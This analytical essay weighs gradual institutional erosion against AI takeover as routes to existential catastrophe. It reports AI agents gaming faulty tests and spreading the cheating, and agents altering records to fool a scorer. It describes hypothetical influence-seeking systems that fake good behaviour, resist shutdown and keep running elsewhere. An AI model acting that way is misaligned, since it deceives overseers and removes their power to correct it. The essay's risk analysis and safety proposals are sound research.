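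In the decisive case, a single superintelligence can reach almost every part of society, and each resource it gains helps it gain more. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt some part of society. These disruptions make one another worse, and society slowly loses its ability to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, which she calls MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Convincing fakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals steal identities through smart refrigerators and mirrors, and people censor themselves because they assume they are being watched. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted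 the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, because people no longer trust one another or the authorities. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks make more mistakes in the chaos. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

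Hyper-optimisers cause only part of this. Somebody launches the cyberattack on purpose, and governments choose to spy on their citizens. But the companies that automate jobs faster than workers can retrain, and then oppose the taxes that would support those workers, are pursuing profit in the ordinary way. They unintentionally weaken society, which someone else's attack then destroys.

### Why would nobody rebuild?

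One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

That explains how a collapse could spread across the world, but not why it would last. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level the next year.

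Societies often recover with help from outside. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the use of writing for about four centuries, until they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. If every society collapsed at once, there would be no outside society to help. Still, people have invented writing independently at least three times, so recovery from a worldwide collapse might be slower but still possible. The survivors would also have books, crops and enormous amounts of scrap metal.

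A collapse would be permanent only if something kept preventing recovery for thousands of years. A ruined climate or an engineered disease might do that, or there might be too few survivors to sustain a population. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes AI-designed pathogens and large wars, either of which could perhaps prevent recovery, but she doesn't explain how. She describes recovery as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility, which is a more cautious claim than the hypothesis itself.

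Small harms also accumulate only if they arrive faster than people repair them. A bank that takes six months to fix its defences after a serious fraud will recover if it suffers one a year, but may never catch up if it suffers four. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative case zigzags upwards to allow for partial recoveries. She acknowledges that nobody has a tested model of how the feedback loops interact, and calls for simulations that researchers could check against historical data.

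Human extinction might not end civilisation on Earth permanently. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation within the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth remains habitable. If none did, he gives a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Human extinction would still be a permanent loss to anyone who cares specifically about people, but the prospect of a successor species makes permanent loss less likely under definitions that cover all Earth-originating intelligent life.

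### What kills us and how we die

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, had already argued that researchers paid too much attention to spectacular disasters. They borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues distinguish hazards from vulnerabilities. A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness in society, such as buildings that can't withstand the shaking. Exposure is the contact between the two, so fragile buildings are exposed if they stand in an earthquake zone.

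The potato blight of the 1840s shows why vulnerability matters. The disease reached many European countries, but about a million people died in Ireland, where roughly a third of the population depended on potatoes.

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has built a defence, for example against asteroids. People create some through carelessness, and they keep others on purpose, as when an intelligence agency finds a flaw in important software and leaves it unrepaired so it can attack rival states later.

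Hyper-optimisers mainly create vulnerabilities through carelessness. Competition makes farms around the world plant the same few staple crops because they are the most profitable, so a single engineered disease could destroy much of the world's food. A firm that pursues only profit also has a reason to do without a spare warehouse or a second supplier, which costs money every year and earns nothing until there is a crisis. This may be a reasonable bet for each firm, but society as a whole loses its reserves when firms all make it.

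The formula supports Kasirzadeh's claim that a weakened society could fall to a modest shock. Because the three factors are multiplied, halving a society's vulnerability would also halve the risk from every hazard that depends on that vulnerability. But the formula has no separate factor for recovery. If a society had a 5% chance of collapsing, and a collapse had a 10% chance of being permanent, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 0.5%. Some of the measures that Liu and colleagues discuss, such as refuges and alternative sources of food, would reduce both chances by making a collapse less likely and recovery easier.

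Collapse could therefore plausibly turn slow harm into a disaster, but it is a weak explanation of why the disaster would be permanent. For the damage to be permanent, the effects of collapse would have to be about as bad as those of the sudden catastrophes Kasirzadeh contrasts it with.

### How AI could preserve an institution

A society could also keep working in a form that nobody can change. So far, no regime has been able to last indefinitely, partly because its founders die and can't be sure the next generation will share their values. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how advanced AI might remove this limit, and MacAskill summarises their argument.

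Suppose a world government wants to preserve its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives the AGI the goal of enforcing it. The government puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution, and stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The working copies might drift from their original goal as they learn, so the government occasionally reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever it was unsure what the Constitution meant.

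Other technologies could also help a regime last. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A government that could design its citizens' values wouldn't need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel. And once people had invented nearly everything possible, new technology would no longer upset the existing order.

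A government wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who are secure for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, which they use to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the leaders have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which together last 10,230 years. If every stage lasted only 10 years, the same failure rate would give them almost no chance of lasting that long. The point of no return might therefore come well before anyone has the technology to preserve a regime indefinitely.

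This plan gives a reason to expect the chance of recovery to fall year after year. But it requires people to give an AGI a precise goal and confirm that the AGI still has that goal, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 suggest that developers can't yet do this reliably. If they never learn how, a government that tried to preserve itself this way might lose control of the AGI instead. Permanent lock-in by a human institution may therefore depend on solving the same technical problem that makes people worry about AI takeover.

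MacAskill is not certain that any of this will happen. He expects this century's events to resolve about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Can nobody in particular lock in the future?

A world government has a ruler who can decide to preserve it, but much institutional erosion would happen in an economy that nobody controls. Some definitions of lock-in exclude such an economy. Riedel's earlier one, which *what is lock in* quotes, requires a single AGI-run authority with stable values. MacAskill counts competition between companies, countries and ideologies among the causes of change in history, so a world of competing firms ought to be harder to make permanent than a dictatorship.

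*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in more broadly. A feature of the world is locked in after a certain time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then and much less afterwards. MacAskill points out that a society could be locked into a range of changing conditions, such as an endless cycle of booms and busts. By this definition, an economy's indifference to people could be locked in even if every firm in it failed and was replaced.

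Railway track width is a small example of an arrangement that lasts without anyone in charge of it. More than half of the world's track has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width that spread from early English railways. No government imposes it worldwide, but a railway that chose another width could not easily exchange trains with its neighbours. Such arrangements can still change when enough people act together. In 1886 the railways of the American South, which had used a different width, agreed to convert about 11,500 miles of track and did so in roughly two days.

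Going back would be much harder if people had lost the ability to do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may by then have no workable alternative to its AI systems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls the point at which this loss becomes irreversible the "reversibility threshold". Institutions can still find the resources to rebuild human expertise before that point, but afterwards rebuilding would be so expensive, and compete so directly with highly efficient AI systems, that no institution would find it rational.

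The United States had a mild version of this problem when it needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. It had closed the factory, kept few records and lost most of the staff who knew the process, so engineers spent years relearning how to make it. They succeeded because the government was willing to pay. A loss of skill is permanent only if nobody is ever willing and able to pay for relearning it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends keeping human experts, independent backup systems and tested plans for switching over, which would all make relearning cheaper.

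Competition could prevent anyone from ever paying for reform. In the earlier example of the frugal and generous firms, the generous firms' share of the economy fell from half to 13% in 200 years, although nobody was trying to stop them. If reform depends on the power of those who want it, it would become less likely as their share of the economy fell. This is the best reason to think that an economy without a ruler could come to operate permanently without regard to human welfare.

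The result would still be less entrenched than a dictatorship. An AGI that guards a constitution looks for reformers and stops them, whereas an indifferent market only makes reform expensive. Any of the ways out of competition that Assadi describes, such as strong coordination, could also end this state. It would also end if one competitor defeated all the others, because that competitor would then rule the economy.

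MacAskill describes one arrangement that could be permanent without anyone in charge. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whichever groups claimed the stars first, or outbid others for them if governments auctioned them, could keep them indefinitely. The stars could be claimed surprisingly soon after advanced AI arrives, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy would probably take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

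However, such a strong defence would also free each owner from pressure to compete, so an indifferent owner could become kinder without losing out to rivals. Whether it did would depend on its goals by then.

### Would people fight back?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that these slow scenarios leave out most of what people do when a new technology threatens them, as if they would just watch their society slide towards catastrophe. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises Kulveit and colleagues for counting only the feedback that speeds up the loss, and the same criticism applies to Kasirzadeh's scenario. Negative feedback works the other way, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because a room is too warm. Protests, strikes, new laws and lost elections can counteract the loss in a similar way.

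He expects conflict instead. People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry may defend it, while those who have lost their jobs or autonomy organise against it. The skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Countries will also respond differently. He thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers could soften the shock there, and that China's government could impose tighter controls, so he doubts that every country will decline in the same way. A society that kept its people's influence might later help others recover theirs, as the Phoenicians helped the Greeks, if competition did not ruin it first.

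Jedlička also suggests that resistance may begin before the most capable AI exists. People who believe that such AI is coming may change laws, investment and politics enough to alter how it develops, or even prevent it. He calls this a "social singularity".

His historical examples give his argument mixed support. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made the crime punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers against them, and the machines stayed. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s did not stop mechanisation either. But the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios still needed them because AI could not yet write the scripts, whereas the Luddites' employers already had the machines and could find other workers to run them.

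### A river cleaned in time and a fishery closed too late

London's sewers are an example of successful reform. In the early 1850s the city's waste flowed into the Thames, and some private companies drew drinking water from it. Cholera killed more than 10,000 Londoners in 1853 and 1854. Engineers had plans for new sewers, but arguments about cost and design delayed construction. In the hot summer of 1858, the river smelled so bad that members of Parliament could hardly bear to use the rooms that overlooked it. Within weeks they passed a law to pay for the sewers. London's last big cholera outbreak, in 1866, mostly struck the East End, which the new sewers did not yet serve.

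Canada's northern cod fishery shows what can happen when reform comes too late. In 1968 fleets caught about 800,000 tonnes of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Government scientists later overestimated how many fish were left, partly because they relied on trawler catches, which can stay high while the stock shrinks if the remaining fish gather in dense shoals. The government closed the fishery in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. It reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

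The people with power in London could smell the sewage, and the river became cleaner once it stopped flowing in. In Canada the damage was hard to see until it was severe, and the fish could not recover quickly. Jedlička accepts that some dangers become clear only after society depends on what causes them, citing fossil fuels. He also warns against survivorship bias: we know that societies have often corrected themselves because we live in one that survived.

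A loss of human influence might be even harder to notice than a shortage of cod, because daily life could keep improving while it happened. Official complaints procedures could help hide it. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, an institution that appears to take objections seriously gains the legitimacy to hand more decisions to AI.

Neither case tests the most worrying possibility, which is that gradual disempowerment would damage the means of correcting the harm. Parliament could still pass laws in 1858, and Canada's government could still close a fishery in 1992. The best reply to Jedlička is therefore that resistance depends on leverage, and people may have lost theirs by the time they want to use it. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off any revolution.

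People would lose their leverage gradually and could use it in the meantime, so this reply doesn't show that resistance would fail. It does suggest that Jedlička's objection is strongest in the early decades. Suppose the chance of a successful reform starts at 5% a year and halves every 20 years as people lose leverage. Reform would then have about a 53% chance of succeeding in the first 20 years and a 77% chance of succeeding eventually. But if 40 years passed without a successful reform, the chance of one ever happening would be about 31%.

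## What separates institutional erosion from AI takeover?

Institutional erosion and an AI takeover could both leave AI systems running the factories, ministries and armies, with nobody able to reverse this. They differ in how it would happen, so a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other.

Institutional erosion contrasts more sharply with AI takeover than with loss of control in general. In a takeover, AI systems gain power by acting against people's attempts to stop them. "Loss of control" is too broad a term for this contrast because its passive kind covers some erosion, and Kulveit and colleagues apply the term to gradual disempowerment, which involves no coordinated power-seeking by AI systems.

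### Six questions and six cases

Six questions might separate the two routes:

1. How fast does it happen?
2. How many agents take part?
3. Does the misalignment lie in a system's goals or in the incentives between actors?
4. Do the AI systems obey their operators, meaning the people or organisations that run them?
5. Does anything plan to resist correction?
6. Would the danger disappear if every AI system followed its operator's intentions?

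The table applies these questions to six cases, some of which are neither takeover nor erosion. "Faithful AI" in the last column means AI that follows its operator's intentions.

| Case | Speed | Agents | Where the misalignment lies | Do AI systems obey? | Who plans to resist correction? | Would faithful AI remove the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI agent seizes power | Days to decades | One | The agent's goals | No | The agent | Yes |
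| Many AI agents cooperate to seize power | Days to decades | Many | The agents' goals | No | The agents | Yes |
| Obedient AI-run firms displace people | Usually decades | Many | Incentives between firms | Yes | Perhaps the owners | Mostly not |
| A human ruler seizes power with obedient AI | Days to decades | One person, many machines | The ruler's goals | Yes | The ruler | No, the ruler relies on it |
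| An ordinary company does harm | Usually years | One firm or industry | The firm's goal and the rules around it | It may not use any | The firm's lawyers and lobbyists | No |
| Infrastructure failures cascade | Hours or days | Many | Perhaps nowhere | Yes, until they break | Nobody | Only partly |

Speed affects how long people have to respond, but it doesn't distinguish institutional erosion from AI takeover. A takeover can be slow, although people usually picture it as sudden. The East India Company won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and needed roughly another century of wars and treaties to control most of India. An AI system could gain power in the same piecemeal way. Institutional erosion could also be fast, since obedient firms could displace people quickly if software made most of the decisions.

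The number of agents doesn't separate institutional erosion from AI takeover either. An economy of obedient firms contains many agents, but about 700 AI agents also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The count can also be arbitrary, since a thousand copies of one model with one goal could be counted as a thousand agents or as one.

Obedience and resistance to correction are more useful, though neither is enough alone. A coding system that wipes a database against instructions is disobedient, but it hasn't seized anything. Tobacco companies planned for decades to resist correction, and they did it without AI. The two takeovers are the only cases in which AI systems both disobey their operators and plan to resist correction, but that follows largely from the definition of a takeover. The last column is more informative because it concerns the remedy, which also differs for the takeovers.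 Faithful AI would prevent both of them, but a human ruler could use faithful AI to stage a coup.

A harder case arises when an obedient AI resists correction on its owner's behalf. Suppose a government orders a mine to close, and the owner tells the company's AI to fight the order. The AI hires lawyers, moves money abroad and locks the inspectors out. The inspectors would see the same resistance whether or not the owner still controlled the AI. If the owner can still call it off, the government can fine or arrest the owner to press for that, but this won't help if the AI carries on after the owner tells it to stop.

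### A whimper, then a bang

The table separates the cases more cleanly than written scenarios do. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), for example, describes two failures, the second of which grows out of the first.

The first comes from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Machine learning can try a vast number of strategies against a measurable target, so it improves our ability to persuade Bob much faster than our ability to help him.

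The same thing happens across society. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Legislators learn to look as if they are solving problems. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and spend the money trying to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that the spending had an effect. By then even the owners have lost their influence, so this outcome is bleaker than one in which a few rich people hold all the power.

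In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people at first notice such problems and choose better proxies. Eventually that work also becomes too complicated for them, and they hand it to machines that pursue measurable targets of their own. A country that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily.

The second failure begins in AI training, which searches through many possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these may be attempts to gain influence, and they would score well too, because a system gains influence by scoring well. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas only a narrow range matches what the trainers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on good behaviour before they are clever enough to fake it.

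If influence-seeking systems appeared, they would be hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice would reward them for seeming nice. At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one might fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with its customers' money. If people were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to take stronger action.

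At some point society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have less to gain from cooperating than from securing a strong position after a collapse. Christiano expects the crisis to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would misbehave, the disruption would put others into conditions they never met in training, and the failures would spread. People could not rebuild as they can after an ordinary accident, because they would be left with capable, influence-seeking systems that they could not get rid of. People might also lose control without any visible disaster, for example if generals gave an order and the army ignored it.

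This second failure, which Christiano calls the "bang", is a takeover, even though no single system leads it and the systems may never have had a shared plan. Each changes its behaviour when doing so becomes advantageous.

Christiano's "whimper" scenario looks like institutional erosion, but in it AI systems pursue the targets people gave them and miss what those people meant. AI that did what people meant would prevent much of the harm. For example, an AI adviser that was trying to help its investor would not fake the results. Christiano presents both this scenario and AI takeover as problems that arise if nobody learns to make AI systems do what their operators intend. An observer might also struggle to tell which failure was under way, because Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy.

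### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) puts more of the blame on competition. In the main story, software companies sell a program that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, electricity and robots. They eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outsiders, and their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

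Goods become extremely cheap, which makes the firms hard to oppose. American competition law is mainly about harm to consumers, and these consumers are doing very well. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms are well defended and people depend on them for food and power. The firms then use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until no humans remain.

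Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, firms automate engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators try hard to keep up, but countries with looser rules boom and the strict ones relax theirs. A much faster version begins with programs that make deals in a digital currency. There are five of them after a month, and after five months they have arrangements with almost every major company. After a year, their robots are building 100,000 free houses a day, which makes them very popular. During the second year, their factories begin to cover the Earth.

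Critch's main point is that all the versions end the same way. A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends towards a result regardless of who carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the friend catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Keeping one friend away from the restaurant may even be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course, because if one firm refuses to automate, another takes its customers.

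One could explain the production web as many agents destroying humanity together, or as competition gradually excluding people. Critch regards these explanations as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. Misalignment may therefore lie in both goals and incentives. The first explanation suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, and the second suggests reducing competition and finding better ways to cooperate. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary.

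The process can also depend more on individuals than the restaurant example suggests. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each build a system to detect attacks and promise to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone, whether machines launch the weapons or people do so on standing instructions. But in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it false. A different officer might have reported an attack. Better-designed warning systems would also help, although, as Critch says, countries would still be deterring threats with threats.

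### Would faithful AI be enough?

The production web is a poor test of whether faithful AI could destroy humanity, because its AI isn't faithful. Critch specifies that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training. A program that served its shareholders would warn them that the oxygen was running out, and would work as hard to secure their food as the factory's steel. Political leaders' own AI advisers would give them the same warning. A few governments control most of the world's military power, so their leaders could force the companies to stop, and would want to because their own lives would be at risk.

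The best reply is that competition can make a faithful system less faithful. A board that reviews its AI's decisions every week will be slower than a rival that reviews them once a year, so it tells the AI to stop asking for approval. The AI warns that it will understand the board's wishes less well, but the board goes ahead because other boards are doing the same. Nobody has disobeyed an order, yet each company now acts a little less as its directors want, and the gap could become large if this happens many times.

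This makes drift plausible, but it doesn't explain why the owners would let it continue to extinction, since they breathe the same air as everyone else. Harm that spares the owners is much easier to explain. When a firm replaces its staff and profits rise, even a faithful AI has no reason to warn the shareholders. Making every AI system faithful to its operator would therefore probably prevent the extinction that ends the production web scenario, but it would leave much of gradual disempowerment in place. Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system successfully pursues its goals.

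A small version of this has already appeared in experiments. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which AI agents in a market divided products between them or competed less, although nobody had told them to collude. Each agent did its own job well, so testing them one at a time might have revealed nothing wrong. Their owners would have profited at the customers' expense. The paper proposes changing the agents' incentives by monitoring, rewarding and penalising whole groups of them, roughly as competition law does with human firms.

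The answer to the sixth question therefore depends on whose intentions count, and most people would not operate any important AI system.

### Crises that build up unnoticed

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh draws the distinction differently in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to Cappelen and colleagues. She borrows Kasirzadeh's contrast between decisive and accumulative risks but puts more weight on their causes. In her account, decisive risks, such as nuclear war, come from an agent, or a group acting together on purpose, with centralised control over something that could destroy humanity. Accumulative risks, such as a financial crisis, come from many connected systems that nobody controls as a whole.

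The 2008 financial crisis developed over decades of deregulation, without any single bank manipulating the world economy. Banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did little damage and nobody had a reason to tighten the rules. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock spread through the whole system.

Institutional erosion complicates two of the survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues tell. In one, humanity survives because AI progress plateaus before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy us. But a plateau would not protect a society that weakened itself by using ordinary AI everywhere. In the other, an accident might frighten people into a ban. Vredenburgh replies that a weakening system may absorb every shock until one breaks it, leaving no earlier accident that would prompt a ban. A regulator who deliberately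 allowed accidents in the hope of a ban would also be using the victims as a mere means to help others.

The precautionary principle, which holds that governments should avoid policies that might do very serious harm, is difficult to apply for a related reason. Vredenburgh points out that it doesn't specify whether to judge a single decision or the whole series. Suppose a government forbids any project with more than a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and companies propose 1,000 projects that each carry a 0.01% chance. Each project would pass on its own, but together they carry a chance of about 9.5% if the risks are independent. Vredenburgh recommends testing the resilience of entire systems instead, as central banks do when they calculate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

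Her distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is useful for choosing what to monitor, but it does not match the one between takeover and erosion. A human ruler with obedient AI has centralised control, so the danger is decisive even though no AI takes over. Christiano's "bang" is a takeover without centralised control. A cascade of infrastructure failures is accumulative but does not displace anyone. In August 2003, for example, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, power lines sagged into trees, and about 50 million people lost electricity. The machines had no goal that conflicted with anyone's, and most people had power again within a few days.

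### How one route can lead to the other

Erosion can make a takeover easier by removing the alternatives to AI. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. He says that if people later wanted to take the work back, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workforce could stop them.

A takeover attempt in 2026 would have to overcome the people who run power stations, data centres and armies. After a few decades of erosion, AI might already be doing those jobs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems will one day try to seize power. If the attempt would succeed 5% of the time in a society that could manage without AI and 50% of the time in one that couldn't, erosion raises the chance of a takeover from 1% to 10%. I invented these numbers to illustrate how relying on obedient AI systems could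 make it easier for disobedient ones to take over later, and the disobedient ones might just be upgraded versions of the same systems.

A power-seeking AI system could also contribute to institutional erosion, because it has a reason to encourage dependence. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to begin by giving sensible policy advice so that people consult them more. From outside, this would look like ordinary erosion, with each ministry choosing to use a helpful product, although the system would be trying to make itself indispensable.

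A failed takeover might speed up erosion. After a serious attack by rogue AI, frightened governments could put all advanced systems under a few officials and require the systems to obey them strictly. That would make another attack less likely, but it would also give those officials the obedient systems a dictator needs. Governments could also keep more human staff and backup systems, which would guard against both dangers.

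### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 AI agents, that show individual and systemic failure combining on a small scale. Each agent had to submit code that solved a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

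Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

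Most agents cheated too once the record contained one cheat labelled "accepted". The table shows how many cheated in an experiment that varied how many accepted cheats the agents could see.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one.

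Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the decision to accept the cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted.

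Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of the code carried an acceptance label. Without warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The results fit both kinds of explanation. Claude's record suggests that the fault is in the individual model, since a team of agents that always followed the rule would have had no rule-breaking to spread. But GPT-5.6 Luna had the same training and the same rule in every condition, and its behaviour depended on what the system around it accepted. A company has a similar problem if its code of conduct forbids lying but its bonus scheme rewards it. It could hire more honest staff or change the bonuses. Vaid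 suggests the second kind of fix, in which the system accepts code only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

The experiments are less informative about either route to catastrophe. The agents broke a rule, but they gained no power by doing so and did not resist correction. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the tasks were unusual because cheating was the only way to pass. The habit also did not always carry over to new problems. Later in the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

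Still, safety tests usually examine one model at a time, and such a test would have rated GPT-5.6 Luna as fairly honest. Finding out whether an automated firm was safe would require testing the firm as a whole.

### Telling the routes apart early

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure erosion, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and the share of output that comes from AI rather than labour or other capital. These measures would be good warnings, but they would also rise before many takeovers. To distinguish erosion from takeover, people need to watch what AI systems do when their operators' wishes change.

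| Observation | Under erosion | During a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| An owner orders a profitable system to stop | It stops, and the owner loses money | It stalls, or keeps running somewhere else |
| Supervisors stop watching | Its behaviour hardly changes | Its behaviour gets worse |
| Auditors trace money and computing power | They find owners who approved the spending | They find accounts or machines that nobody authorised |
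| AI systems from rival firms deal with one another | Each tries to benefit its own firm | They help one another at their firms' expense |

None of these signs is conclusive. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records of their own actions to fool an automatic scorer, which could be mistaken for the start of a takeover. Colluding sellers that are making both their owners richer may appear to be helping one another against those owners. Overlooking a system that does seek influence is more dangerous. If such a system expects to lose a fight today, it will stop when its owner tells it to, and its obedience will look just like a faithful system's.

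Realistic shutdown drills would help tell the two apart, especially if the system couldn't distinguish a drill from a real shutdown. A bank could run for a week each year without its AI, just as hospitals regularly test their backup generators. If the system tried to avoid being switched off, the bank would have evidence of the kind of behaviour that leads to a takeover. If it shut down at once but the staff could no longer process a payment, the bank would have found institutional erosion.

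## What depends on calling it an existential risk?

Precautions such as running a bank without its AI for a week each year would cost money, and neither governments nor charities can pay for every precaution at once. Calling a danger existential is a way of saying it should come first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) traces this idea to Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone acting for the good of the world as a whole should maximise the chance of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

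Concern about existential risk also attracts money and influence. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

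Kulveit and colleagues titled the machine-learning conference version of their paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In it, they emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Researchers are needed to develop one, and calling the process an existential risk is one way to recruit them.

### Should the label cover erosion?

Suppose two dangers each have a 5% chance of destroying nearly all of the future's value, one through a rogue AI system and the other through obedient firms. Someone who cares about the loss has no more reason to worry about the first just because a rogue agent would cause it. They might still spend more on whichever was easier to prevent. But if they reserved the term "existential risk" for takeover and then used it to set priorities, they would overlook the danger from firms, which is half of the total.

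Nielsen (2025) gives another reason for a broad label in *ASI existential risk*. Many people find it implausible that an AI system would go rogue, and he thinks this has led them to dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. His own main worry is that very capable AI would help people make weapons such as engineered viruses. An economist who expects AI to do as it is told may make the same mistake about hyper-optimisers, dismissing the risk before hearing how they could affect people's influence.

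The case against a broad label is that almost any serious social harm could lead to catastrophe through a long enough chain of events. Loi and colleagues describe one in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and the world can't respond to an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI misalignment. If such a chain were enough, every wrongful arrest would count as an existential risk, and the term would no longer help people decide which dangers to prioritise. "Existential risk factor" is a better term for the early links in the chain.

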